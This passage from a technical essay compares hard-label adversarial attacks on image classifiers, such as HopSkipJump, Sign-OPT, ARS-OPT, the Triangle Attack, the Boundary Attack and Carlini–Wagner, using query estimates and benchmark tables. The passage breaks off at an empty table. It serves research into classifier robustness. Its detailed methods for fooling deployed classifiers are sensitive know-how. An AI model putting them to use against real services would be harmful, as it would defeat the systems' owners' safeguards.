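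With ideal steps, HopSkipJump needs about 5,500 probes to get from 20d to 2d on Tiny ImageNet, compared with an estimated 8,700 queries for the Boundary Attack. Averaging therefore reduces the count by a little over a third, though the binary searches add some queries back. Both estimates assume ideal step sizes, but HopSkipJump depends much less on them because a probe is useful whichever label comes back. The probes in a round are also independent, so the attacker can send them all at once.

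### Why the estimate needs a point on the boundary

If z is too far inside the target class, all the probes keep the label, and their sum is just a random vector. Suppose z lies a distance h inside a flat boundary. A probe crosses the boundary only if its direction has a component of more than h/r against the normal. On Tiny ImageNet the typical component is 0.009, so almost no probe crosses when h is a twentieth of r. A useful mixture of labels requires h to be around r/√n or less, which is about a hundredth of r.

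Larger probes would allow a larger gap, but real boundaries curve, and the error this causes in the estimate grows with the square of the probe size r. The researchers therefore set r to the image's distance from the original before the binary search, divided by n. They continue the search until the remaining interval is n^(−3/2) times that distance, so the gap is at most r/√n. This takes 21 queries on Tiny ImageNet and 26 on ImageNet, whereas ten are enough for a good blend. When the researchers varied the probe size on CIFAR-10 from a hundredth to 100 times the recommended value, the recommended value gave the highest average cosine.

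They also correct for an uneven split of labels by subtracting the average of φ from each value. If 90 of 100 probes keep the label, the average is 0.8, so each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other ten gets −1.8. Without this correction, the 90 directions would add mostly noise.

These probes are very small. In the Tiny ImageNet example, they change each colour value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. Saving the probe images as ordinary image files would round away almost all of these changes, so the published settings work only if the classifier accepts unrounded values.

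The researchers suggest that a defender could exploit the attack's reliance on the boundary by adding an "unknown" label for low-confidence images. This may be less effective than it sounds against a targeted attack, because the attacker can treat "unknown" as a failure and follow the boundary between "unknown" and the target class, although that boundary lies farther from the original image.

### How close HopSkipJump gets

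The researchers compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and Opt-attack, an early ray search. The table shows median L2 distances for targeted attacks on ResNets, using 1,000 images for each CIFAR data set and 100 for ImageNet. All three attacks used the same random target classes and starting images.

| Data set | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt-attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
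| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 5.91 | 4.76 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 9.30 | 12.43 | 6.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 7.40 | 8.34 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 1.61 | 4.06 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump gets closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does in 20,000. It starts slowly partly because 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds on ImageNet, while 20,000 allow about 42. After 1,000 queries, it is more than twice as far from the original on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has equally large images but a tenth as many classes, so something besides image size also matters. Without a target class, the median distance on ImageNet is already 9.75 after 1,000 queries and falls to 0.84 after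 20,000.

The gap between HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack in this table is probably too large. When Tashiro and colleagues ran both attacks against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a distance of 34.0 after 5,000 queries, close to the 38.79 here, but the Boundary Attack reached 41.9, about half of the 82.91 here. Since HopSkipJump's results roughly agree, the difference is likely due to the Boundary Attack's settings. By interpolation, HopSkipJump would have needed about 7,000 queries in their test to match the Boundary Attack's distance after 10,000. This is close to the one-third saving from the flat-boundary estimate.

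### Searching over rays

A ray search starts from the original and asks how far it has to go in a given direction before the label becomes t. For a direction u of length 1, the answer is

g(u) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λu) = t

If the ray never enters the target class, g(u) is infinite. The closest image of the target class lies along the direction with the smallest g, so the attack tries to minimise g.

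Interpolation evaluates g once. The starting image supplies the direction, and binary search finds the distance, which was 20.0 in the Tiny ImageNet example. If the line enters the target class more than once, binary search may return a later crossing than the one that defines g. A ray search goes on to turn the ray slightly and measure the distance again.

This formulation helps because g usually changes gradually as the ray turns, whereas the label changes abruptly. On a flat boundary, for example, g is d/cos θ. An attacker can therefore minimise g with standard methods for smooth functions, even though the classifier returns only labels. In a targeted attack, however, g can jump. If a ray passes through a narrow bulge of the target class, a small turn may miss the bulge, and g then jumps to the distance at which the ray next enters the class, or to infinity if it never does.

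Opt-attack measures the slope of g in random directions e:

(g(u + σe) − g(u))/σ, where σ is a small number

Each new value of g needs its own binary search, which must be precise enough to detect a small difference. With 20 queries per search, a single estimate that measures 200 directions would take 4,000 queries.

Sign-OPT needs only one query per direction because it estimates only the sign of the slope, not its size. It turns the ray slightly and tests the image at the old distance, g(u). If the label is t, the target class begins no farther away than before, and the attack counts the turn as an improvement. Otherwise, it counts the turn as a change for the worse. It then gives each direction the matching sign and adds them up, as HopSkipJump does, typically using 200 directions.

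*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* gives a formula for the accuracy of this estimate. With 200 random directions on ImageNet, the estimate's average cosine with the true gradient of g is about 0.029. The researchers say that using signs sacrifices a lot of accuracy, but for random directions the loss is well worth accepting, because measuring the exact slopes along the same 200 directions would raise the cosine only to about 0.036.

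Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are described differently but work in similar ways. Sign-OPT makes its test image by moving the current image sideways and then pulling it back to the same distance from the original, as the Boundary Attack does in its sideways move. HopSkipJump doesn't pull its probes back. On a flat boundary, HopSkipJump estimates the normal, and Sign-OPT estimates the part of the normal perpendicular to the ray, which is the part that matters for turning the ray.

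### Adding directions from surrogate models

A surrogate can suggest a direction much better than a random one. The ideal suggestion would be the gradient of the surrogate's own g, but binary search has no gradient to compute. *Boosting Ray Search* gets around this by finding the surrogate's boundary along the ray and holding that distance fixed. It then computes the gradient of the following quantity with respect to the direction:

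h = highest score of any other class − score of the target class

The researchers prove that this gradient is proportional to the one they want, and they use it in two attacks. Prior-Sign-OPT adds the surrogate's direction to the random ones and tests its sign with a single query. This gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each random direction, however good it is. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the surrogate improves the estimate if its cosine with the true gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.61, and makes it worse above that range. A perfect surrogate would lower the cosine of the final estimate from 0.20 to 0.07, because it would be combined with 199 equally weighted random directions.

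Prior-OPT avoids this problem by using binary search to measure the slope of g along each surrogate direction. It also combines the random directions into one vector, using only the sign of the slope along each, and measures the slope along that vector. It then weights the surrogate directions and the combined vector by their measured slopes, so a poor surrogate direction gets little weight. If the surrogate direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient on ImageNet, the cosine of the estimate from 200 directions rises from 0.029 to about 0.10. On a flat boundary, the gain from one step grows with the square of the cosine, so this step would gain roughly 12 times as much.

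### Adding momentum

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT move downhill from the current direction and then start a fresh estimate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, introduce ARS-OPT, which also uses the results of earlier rounds. It keeps a second vector, m, that accumulates past moves. Each round has three steps:

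1. Blend the current direction u with m to get a look-ahead direction, w = (1 − a)u + a·m, with a between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at w. Signs from random directions give one combined direction, and binary search measures the slope along it.
3. Set the new u by moving downhill from w, and update m with a rescaled version of the same estimate.

The rescaling is necessary because a few random directions capture very little of the gradient. On ImageNet, 200 directions capture less than 0.1% of it on average. Xu and colleagues scale up the estimate so that m follows the true gradient on average, and choose the step size accordingly. A variant called PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions in the same way as Prior-OPT.

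Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining gap to the smallest g shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof is for an idealised version of the attack and assumes that g is smooth and convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. But g depends only on the direction of the vector that describes the ray, not on its length, and a smooth function like this can't be convex unless it is constant. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to g as defined, even for a flat boundary, so the case for momentum depends on the experiments.

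### Targeted results for ray search

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on two networks, the convolutional network Inception-v4 and the vision transformer Swin. All attacks on the same target class used the same starting image. The table shows mean L2 distances. ARS-OPT-S is a version that draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the full image, which has 268,203 colour values for Inception-v4 and 150,528 for Swin.

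| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Inception-v4, 20,000 | Swin, 10,000 | Swin, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 65.2 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 2 | 49.4 | 16.7 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 65.5 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
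| PARS-OPT | 2 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

Neither formulation is consistently better. Sign-OPT does better than HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 but worse on Swin. On another vision transformer, ViT, *Boosting Ray Search* reports almost equal means after 20,000 queries, 8.3 for Sign-OPT and 8.9 for HopSkipJump. One would expect this if the two attacks extract similar information from their queries.

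At 2,000 queries, momentum makes no difference on Inception-v4, presumably because m has had few rounds to accumulate. By 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT's adversarial images are 22% closer to the originals than Sign-OPT's on Inception-v4 and 65% closer on Swin. Xu and colleagues think looking ahead helps the attack avoid local minima.

Surrogates, by contrast, help mainly at the start. Prior-OPT has the lowest distance in the table after 2,000 queries, but by 20,000 it has fallen behind plain Sign-OPT on Inception-v4. On ViT, its mean distance after 20,000 queries is 12.7, about 50% higher than Sign-OPT's. One possible reason is that when the ray doesn't reach class t in the surrogate, the attack substitutes another target class there, and the direction toward that class may not lead toward t. In untargeted attacks, where this can't happen, Prior-OPT with two surrogates stays ahead of Sign-OPT on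 ViT throughout the 10,000-query test.

Searching fewer dimensions greatly reduces the distance to the original image, whichever formulation the attack uses. After 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S is 42% closer to the original than ARS-OPT on Inception-v4 and 46% closer on Swin. QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that takes its probes from a smaller space, reaches a distance of 9.3 on Inception-v4 and 8.9 on Swin, 53% and 30% closer than HopSkipJump. Some of ARS-OPT-S's lead over the older attacks in the table therefore comes from the smaller space and not from momentum. ARS-OPT-S still ends closer than QEBA on both networks.

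Xu and colleagues chose the next class in the ImageNet list as the target. Neighbouring classes are often related, such as two breeds of dog, so these targets may be easier to reach than random ones. The two ray-search papers share most of their researchers and some of their results, so they aren't independent evidence. Tests on CLIP, a newer kind of model that learns from images and their captions, were untargeted.

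### Choosing the first ray

A targeted ray search usually takes its first direction from an image of the target class. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) instead gets its first direction from the original image, without using any queries. It measures how much each band of frequencies varies across the image, draws random noise with the same variation in each band, and keeps only the signs of the noise.

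The attack and its comparison of starting directions are both untargeted. On a ResNet-50, the average L2 distance to the boundary was 28.9 along the new direction, 49.4 along Gaussian noise and 55.2 toward a random image of another class. An attacker who will accept any wrong label therefore gains nothing from using a real image. This result doesn't apply to targeted attacks, because the new direction contains no information about where the target class lies. The frequency pattern might still help a targeted attack choose better probes after starting from a real image.

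### Does the attack have to stay on the boundary?

HopSkipJump returns to the boundary in every round. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, argue that this wastes queries. Their attack uses the triangle formed by the original, the current image and the next one. Let β be the angle at the original and α the angle at the next image. By the law of sines, the new distance is

D′ = D · sin(α + β)/sin α

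D′ is shorter than D whenever β + 2α is more than 180 degrees. When α is at its initial value of 90 degrees, D′ = D·cos β, so turning by 30 degrees around the original shortens the distance by 13%.

The attack picks a random plane through the original and the current image and tries a turn in each direction. It discards the plane if both fail, but if one works, it tries larger turns for a few more queries, keeps the best result and moves to another plane. It never estimates the boundary's normal, and it accepts an image that is well inside the wrong class. The random planes use only the lowest 10% of the image's frequencies, which reduces the number of dimensions to search.

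To test their argument, Wang and colleagues added a binary search back to the boundary after each successful triangle. With a fixed budget of 1,000 queries against a ResNet-18, the success rate fell steadily as the search got longer. The drop was largest under the strictest distortion limit, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per value.

For the Triangle Attack, this is good evidence that the extra searches aren't worth the queries they use. The attack's lead over HopSkipJump is weaker evidence, because the two also differ in the space they search. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack succeeded within 1,000 queries, for three limits on the root-mean-square change.

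| Attack on ResNet-18 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 83.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| Triangle Attack, all pixel values | 39.5% | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| Triangle Attack, low frequencies | 100.0% | 94.0% | 51.5% |

The Triangle Attack falls far behind when it searches the full image, as HopSkipJump does, so most of its lead comes from searching only the low frequencies.

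Attacks that estimate the boundary's normal, such as HopSkipJump, probe around points on the boundary because nearly all probes would return the same label elsewhere. The Triangle Attack doesn't use boundary points this way. Searching for these points also takes a relatively small share of HopSkipJump's queries. On ImageNet, the share is about a fifth in the first round and about 5% by round 25, when each estimate uses 500 probes. The Triangle Attack uses only a handful of queries on each plane, so even a ten-query search after every success would add substantially to its query count.

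Wang and colleagues themselves found that returning to the boundary helped when more queries were available. At the limit of 0.01, the Triangle Attack alone did not exceed a 60% success rate within 10,000 queries. When they switched to QEBA's estimates after 2,000 queries, the combined attack reached 95% in 7,000 queries. The best competing attack needed 9,000 queries to reach 92%.

All these tests were untargeted, and *Boosting Ray Search* lists the Triangle Attack as supporting only untargeted attacks. The closest targeted equivalent is TEA, the edge-based attack described earlier, which also starts away from the boundary and loses its early lead as the budget grows. So leaving the boundary seems to help mainly when the budget is small in targeted attacks too.

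## The three approaches compared at the same number of queries

Shi and colleagues tested all three approaches on targeted attacks, and blending, the simplest, performed best. They used 2,000 Tiny ImageNet images, ten from each class, with five target classes per image. Each label-only attack began from a photograph that the attacked network assigned to the target class. The table shows median L2 distances for four networks. The last row gives the range for Curls & Whey, Shi and colleagues' own attack, with each of the other three networks as the surrogate.

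| Attack | ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 27.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| Boundary Attack | 31.8 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Pointwise | 40.1 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Curls & Whey | 9.4–11.1 | 7.7–9.3 | 7.0–9.1 | 7.5–9.2 |

For the three label-only attacks, the averages are only 0.4 to 1.0 higher than the medians, so a few very bad runs can't explain the ranking. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, but it must run from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255 a distance of 40 would mean a root-mean-square difference of less than half a brightness step, far too little to separate two unrelated photographs.

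Failures don't affect the first three rows, because each of those attacks starts from an image that already has the target label. Ordinary surrogate-based attacks mostly failed on the same task, with medians of about 80 to 83. The penalty for failure here was probably the distance from the photograph to the farthest valid image, in which every value becomes 0 or 1. That distance would be about 85 if brightness values were spread evenly. The challenge's own penalty, the distance to a grey image, is at most 55 at this image size, which is too small to produce these medians.

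Curls & Whey and the other surrogate-based attacks had about 200 queries per image, but Shi and colleagues give no limit for the label-only attacks. The table may therefore compare attacks that were allowed very different numbers of queries.

### Why blending came first

Pointwise needs at least 12,288 queries on these images, so it had barely started when it stopped. It also isn't designed to reduce the L2 distance. If it had 200 queries and every reset succeeded, a median of 40.0 implies that the starting images were about 40.3 from the originals. With 1,000 queries, they would have been about 41.7 away. Its medians also differ by less than 1% between networks, as one would expect if they depend almost entirely on the starting and original images.

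From the same starting distance, blending reduced the distance by roughly a third to two fifths, and the Boundary Attack by only a fifth to a quarter. A walk that starts from the blended image and keeps its best result can't end farther away than the blend, so the Boundary Attack can't have started from the blends in the first row. It most likely started from the unblended photographs.

That alone doesn't explain the gap. Deep inside the target class, almost every step succeeds, and with Foolbox's initial settings each success shortens the distance by 1%. About 47 successes would take the attack from 40 to 25, which would need fewer than 100 queries even at two per step. The reported 31.5 corresponds to only about 24 successes. It also varies by less than 2% between networks, while the blending results vary by 13%, so many of the walks probably ended before reaching the boundary.

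The settings may have come from the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Brendel and colleagues say the challenge's untargeted Boundary Attack baseline used a reduced number of iterations. Shi and colleagues used the challenge's data set and its three targeted baselines, so they may have used similarly short runs.

The Tiny ImageNet example from the earlier sections shows what each attack could achieve with the same number of queries. The starting image is at a distance of 33.3, the blend at 20.0 and the closest image of the target class at 1.0. The table assumes that every Pointwise reset succeeds, and that the Boundary Attack starts from the blend, moves along a flat boundary and always uses the best step sizes.

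| Total queries | Interpolation | Pointwise, at best | Boundary Attack, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 1.9 |

Pointwise would need thousands of successful resets to reach a smaller distance than the blend. Even if it started from the blended image, 990 successful resets would only reduce the distance from 20.0 to 19.2.

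Real walks are much slower than the last column suggests. With 1,000 queries per image, the plain Boundary Attack of Brunner and colleagues reached a median of 20.2 against the challenge's best defences. Those networks are harder to fool than ordinary ones, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 31.5 either. The result still makes it less likely that a properly run Boundary Attack would have stopped at 31.5 on undefended networks.

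### Results of the Adversarial Vision Challenge

The targeted track had 63 participants. The top three entries all relied on surrogate models, including some trained on adversarial images. Two also used the Boundary Attack, and none used Pointwise.

The winning team, Petuum-CMU, used two surrogates trained with TRADES, a method that penalises a network if small changes to an image alter its output. The team averaged the two networks' scores, ran three gradient-based attacks on the averaged scores, and kept the image closest to the original that also fooled the attacked model. As Brendel and colleagues present it, the procedure does not walk along the boundary and checks only three finished images. If all three fail, it returns the original, which counts as a failure, but this is a reasonable risk when the score is a median.

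The second-placed entry, by Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, was the biased version of the Boundary Attack. Brunner and colleagues tested it during the competition on 200 images and the five best defences at that time, with 1,000 queries per image:

| Version | Median L2 distance | Root-mean-square change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Boundary Attack | 20.2 | 46 |
| With low-frequency noise | 15.1 | 35 |
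| With low-frequency noise and surrogate gradients | 9.5 | 22 |

The last column follows from the scoring rules in bethgelab's *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the software package for participants, which scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 before computing distances. The two biases together cut the distance by 53%. The team had no time to add the third bias, the difference mask.

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann came third. They ran two gradient-based attacks on each of 11 surrogates, which gives up to 22 directions from the original image. They measured how far they had to move in each direction to reach the target class, then refined the closest result with the Boundary Attack. If each direction takes about 15 queries, the search uses 330 and leaves two thirds of the query budget for the Boundary Attack. They found that directions from adversarially trained surrogates reached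 the attacked network's boundary at a much smaller distance.

Brendel and colleagues publish no targeted scores for the winners or the baselines. The closest available figure for a baseline is the 20.2 above, which comes from a competitor's own tests. Those tests may have used different settings from the official baseline.

The Pointwise figures look even worse next to the challenge's penalty for a failed attack, which is the original image's distance from a grey image. If two unrelated photographs are 40 apart, each is about 40/√2, or 28, from grey, because the squares of their distances from grey add up to the square of the distance between them. An attack that ended at 40 would therefore have scored better by returning an error, and even the Boundary Attack's 31.5 would have been no better than failing.

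The ranking of the three leading teams reflects more than their attack methods. The organisers scored attacks against the five best defences, and the first- and third-placed teams also finished first and third in the defence track. Both teams therefore attacked their own networks, among others, using surrogates they had trained in similar ways to those networks. Brunner and Diehl used ready-made surrogates from the organisers, which makes their second place more impressive.

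Targeted attacks were much harder. They required substantially larger changes than untargeted attacks, and these changes contained visible features of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza. For the untargeted attack, Brunner and colleagues added random low-frequency patterns and shortened the distance to the original by binary search whenever one worked, so they didn't need a boundary walk. They reached a median distance of 4.28 in 1,000 queries, less than half that of their best targeted result and enough for a top-ten place in the untargeted track.

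### When Pointwise beats the Boundary Attack

In Schott and colleagues' untargeted tests on MNIST, Pointwise got closer to the original image than the Boundary Attack on some classifiers, even in L2 distance. The last column gives an estimate of the Pointwise distance, based on the number of pixels Pointwise changed in their separate L0 test.

| Classifier | Boundary Attack, median L2 | Pointwise, median L2 | Estimate from the pixel count |
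|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Plain network, rounded input | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Madry and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Binary ABS | 6.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| ABS | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The Boundary Attack performs best of the three on all four classifiers that use the original brightness values, but not on the two that round every pixel to black or white.

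On a plain network, many small changes can usually change the label at a smaller L2 distance than a few large ones. For example, if the label changes once the total change across a group of equally important pixels reaches 12, Pointwise can turn 12 pixels from black to white, for an L2 distance of √12, or about 3.5. The Boundary Attack can change 100 pixels by 0.12 each, which has the same effect on the classifier at a distance of 1.2. These distances are almost exactly the two medians in the first row.

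Rounding removes this advantage, because the classifier still sees black after a change of 0.12 to a black pixel. Only a change that reaches the threshold of 0.5 counts, which is why Schott and colleagues moved pixels that had crossed it back to 0.5 after each attack. Since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, an image with k changed pixels then has an L2 distance of about

0.5 · √k

The L2 distance now depends only on the number of changed pixels, which Pointwise is designed to reduce. The median distances imply that Pointwise changed about 14 pixels on the rounded network and the Boundary Attack about 44. On Binary ABS, the corresponding estimates are about 38 and 144.

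The same formula gives the estimates in the table, which are half the square root of the median pixel count for the two rounding classifiers and the full square root for the others. Most are slightly below the measured distances, probably because the L0 test kept the best of ten runs.

Rounding also makes the boundary hard for a random walk to follow. Suppose the wrong label depends on k pixels, all close to the threshold. A small random step moves each pixel to the side that loses the wrong label with a probability of about one half, so all k stay on the side that keeps it only about once in 2ᵏ tries. For 14 pixels, that is about once in 16,384. The Boundary Attack therefore almost stops making progress while many pixels are still changed unnecessarily, whereas Pointwise can restore these pixels one by one.

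I wouldn't expect the same result on colour photographs, even if the classifier rounded their pixel values. Many of those values lie in the middle of the brightness range, so some pixels would need a much smaller change to flip than others, and the L2 distance would no longer depend only on the number of changes. The MNIST tests show which attack suits which kind of classifier, but they don't show which attack is faster, because they had no target class and no common query limit.

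### How quickly each attack improves and why it stops

The table summarises the procedures for a Tiny ImageNet image. It includes HopSkipJump because later boundary-walking attacks use their queries very differently from the original random walk.

| Procedure | Distance it reduces | Queries to first gain | Queries to convergence | Why it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | L2, along one line | Usually 1 or 2 | About 10 | It has located the crossing on the line |
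| Pointwise | L0 | 1 | From 12,288 to about 75 million | No single reset keeps the target label |
| Boundary Attack, from the blend | L2 | About 3 with well-chosen steps | Hundreds of thousands | The inward steps have shrunk almost to zero |
| HopSkipJump, from the blend | L2 | About 145 | More than 20,000 in published tests | It usually runs out of queries first |

The figure for the Boundary Attack's convergence is the number of queries that Brunner and colleagues say it typically needs to match the results of gradient-based attacks. HopSkipJump's first gain comes late because it has to find the boundary precisely, send 100 probes, jump and search again.

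An attack's first improvement can come early but be very small. One successful Pointwise reset shortens the L2 distance by about 0.004% if all the values differ equally, whereas the first successful query of the blending search shortens it by 25% in the Tiny ImageNet example.

Why each attack stopped also determines what more queries could achieve. After blending has converged, the attacker needs another starting image or another method. Repeating a converged Pointwise run in a different random order can still improve the result. The Boundary Attack may also need a new starting point, but at ordinary budgets it is still far from convergence, so the attacker can let it continue.

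### Making the comparison fair

Equal query counts don't guarantee a fair comparison, because attackers may also have different information. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*. They classify the attacks by whether the attacker can query the model before submitting the final image, what the model returns, and how much relevant data the attacker has at the start. They also consider whether pretrained models are available.

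Suya and colleagues found that some studies compare a new attack with baselines that have less information. When they gave surrogate models to one baseline that had lost such a comparison, its improved results overturned the published claim.

The last row of the Curls & Whey table has the same problem. Curls & Whey begins by blending, as the interpolation attack does, but then uses a surrogate's gradient at the blended image to choose the first step away from the original. Its untargeted form also uses the attacked model's scores. The three label-only attacks have access to neither surrogates nor scores. Curls & Whey ends 59% to 71% closer to the original than blending, but the results don't show how much of that improvement comes from its procedure and how much from the extra information.

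The blended start seems to matter a great deal, since surrogate-based attacks without one mostly failed. But Shi and colleagues report no targeted test of Curls & Whey without the blended start. A fairer comparison would be with a Boundary Attack that also had a surrogate. In Brunner and Diehl's challenge entry, which was such an attack, surrogate gradients reduced the distance from 15.1 to 9.5 even though the attack received only labels.

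Starting images and settings can also change the result. In their ImageNet tests, Brunner and colleagues gave the attacks the same original images and target classes, and the same starting point if an attack needed one. Within 15,000 queries, Opt-attack, the early ray search, succeeded on 7% of the images and the plain Boundary Attack on 33%. The paper that introduced Opt-attack had reported the opposite order. Brunner and colleagues suggest that their Boundary Attack did better than in earlier studies because of how they started it or set its step sizes.

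The query budget can also reverse the order of two attacks. In the same tests, a direct transfer attack, which relies entirely on a surrogate's gradients, succeeded on 7% of the images within 500 queries, compared with 1% for the plain Boundary Attack. By 2,500 queries, the Boundary Attack was slightly ahead, at 10% against 8%, and by 15,000 the transfer attack had only reached 9%.

The measure of success can also change which attack looks best. Suya and colleagues observe that attacks that estimate gradients do better when the goal is the smallest possible change, while other attacks tend to do better at finding any adversarial image within a fixed limit, especially an L∞ limit. For the three approaches here, the main choice is between L2 and L0. Judging Pointwise by L2 distance alone ignores its aim of changing few pixels, although in targeted attacks it also lags behind newer methods on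 L0.

Attackers have to consider running time as well as queries. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of by the number of steps, because a faster attack can take more steps in the same time and may succeed more often. The Adversarial Vision Challenge limited both queries and time. An attack had 900 seconds for ten images, and a classifier could take up to 40 milliseconds per query. If the attack used all 1,000 queries per image, the classifier could take 400 of those seconds, leaving 50 seconds per image for the attack's own calculations. Blending and Pointwise need almost none of that time, but a walk that computes a surrogate gradient at every step would have only about 50 milliseconds per step.

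A commercial service, unlike the challenge's classifiers, can also look for runs of near-identical queries.

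## How far each falls short of the smallest perturbation

The smallest perturbation is usually too hard to compute exactly. The best available substitute is the result of a minimum-perturbation attack, which looks for the closest image with the target label, usually by using the network's gradients. A Boundary Attack that runs until it converges ends 5% to 32% farther from the original image than a minimum-perturbation attack does. When Pointwise reaches its query limit on an ImageNet photograph, it leaves about 730 times as many values changed as such an attack does.

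### What gradients add

A gradient gives the effect of a small change to each colour value. At a smooth boundary it points along the normal. An attacker with the network can compute this direction exactly in one backward pass, while HopSkipJump has to estimate it from labels. On Tiny ImageNet, 100 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is 0.072, and by the same reasoning a cosine of 0.7 would take about 18,500 probes.

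The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the image z that minimises

‖z − x‖₂² + c·max(h(z), 0)

where h is again the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class. The first term keeps z close to the original. The second pushes z toward the target class and vanishes once it gets there. If the constant c is too small, the attack never leaves the original class. If c is too large, the first steps rush into the target class by the quickest route, and the attack tends to end too far away. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their tests, this gave a distance within 5% of the one from the best c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

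The attack writes each value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which keeps it in the valid range of 0 to 1 for any w, and adjusts w with Adam, a standard gradient method. Because this search can still get stuck in a local minimum, the attack starts from several random points near the original image.

The scores in h are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. With the probability-based loss that earlier attacks used, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the closest adversarial image, so no single value of c works in both places. The gradients of that loss are therefore most useful close to the boundary, where boundary-walking attacks operate.

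### The Brendel–Bethge attack

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) begins in the same way as the interpolation attack. It takes the closest available image that the network assigns to the target class and runs up to ten steps of binary search toward the original. From the blended image, it follows the boundary as the Boundary Attack does, but calculates each step from gradients instead of drawing random noise.

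Let a(z) be the log-probability of the original class minus that of the target class, so that a(z) = 0 where the two classes tie. Let b be the gradient of a at the current image z. The attack then finds the step δ that minimises

‖z + δ − x‖ subject to b·δ = −a(z), ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r, and 0 ≤ zᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every entry i

The condition on b·δ puts the new image on the boundary if the boundary is flat over the step. (The published formula omits the minus sign, which a linear approximation needs to reach zero.) The limit r keeps the step short enough for the flatness assumption to hold, and the last condition keeps the image valid.

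In the two-dimensional example from the section on the Boundary Attack, the original is at (0, 0), the target class begins at height 1 and the blend is at (3, 1). The gradient shows that the boundary is horizontal. With steps of length 1, the attack moves to (2, 1), (1, 1) and then (0, 1), the point in the target class closest to the original. With no limit on step length, it gets there in one step. In the Tiny ImageNet example, one unrestricted step along a flat boundary would reduce the image's distance from the original from 20.0 to about 1.0, while a Boundary Attack with ideal step sizes needs about 53,000 queries to reach 1.1.

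Real boundaries curve, so the attack recomputes the gradient and repeats the calculation after each step. The L2 version generally needed 10 to 20 queries to come close to its final result, compared with several hundred for Carlini–Wagner. Each of these queries can return a gradient, so the counts are not comparable with those of label-only attacks.

The distance in the formula can be L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 or L∞. General-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived a separate algorithm for each distance. The attack has one main setting, the step limit, and making it 100 times larger or smaller than the best value changed the results by less than 15%. By contrast, a tenfold error in the learning rate of Carlini–Wagner worsened its results by almost 50%.

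The definition of the targeted Brendel–Bethge attack compares the target class only with the original class, so a third class may have the highest score at a point where those two tie. An implementation therefore also has to check that the classifier predicts the target class. Carlini and Wagner's function h avoids this problem by using the highest score among all other classes.

### Targeted results with gradients

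Brendel and colleagues tested the attacks on six networks, five of which had some defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had trained two of these on adversarial images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The table gives median L2 distances for targeted attacks on 1,000 images per network. DDN is a faster alternative to Carlini–Wagner.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
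|---|---|---|---|
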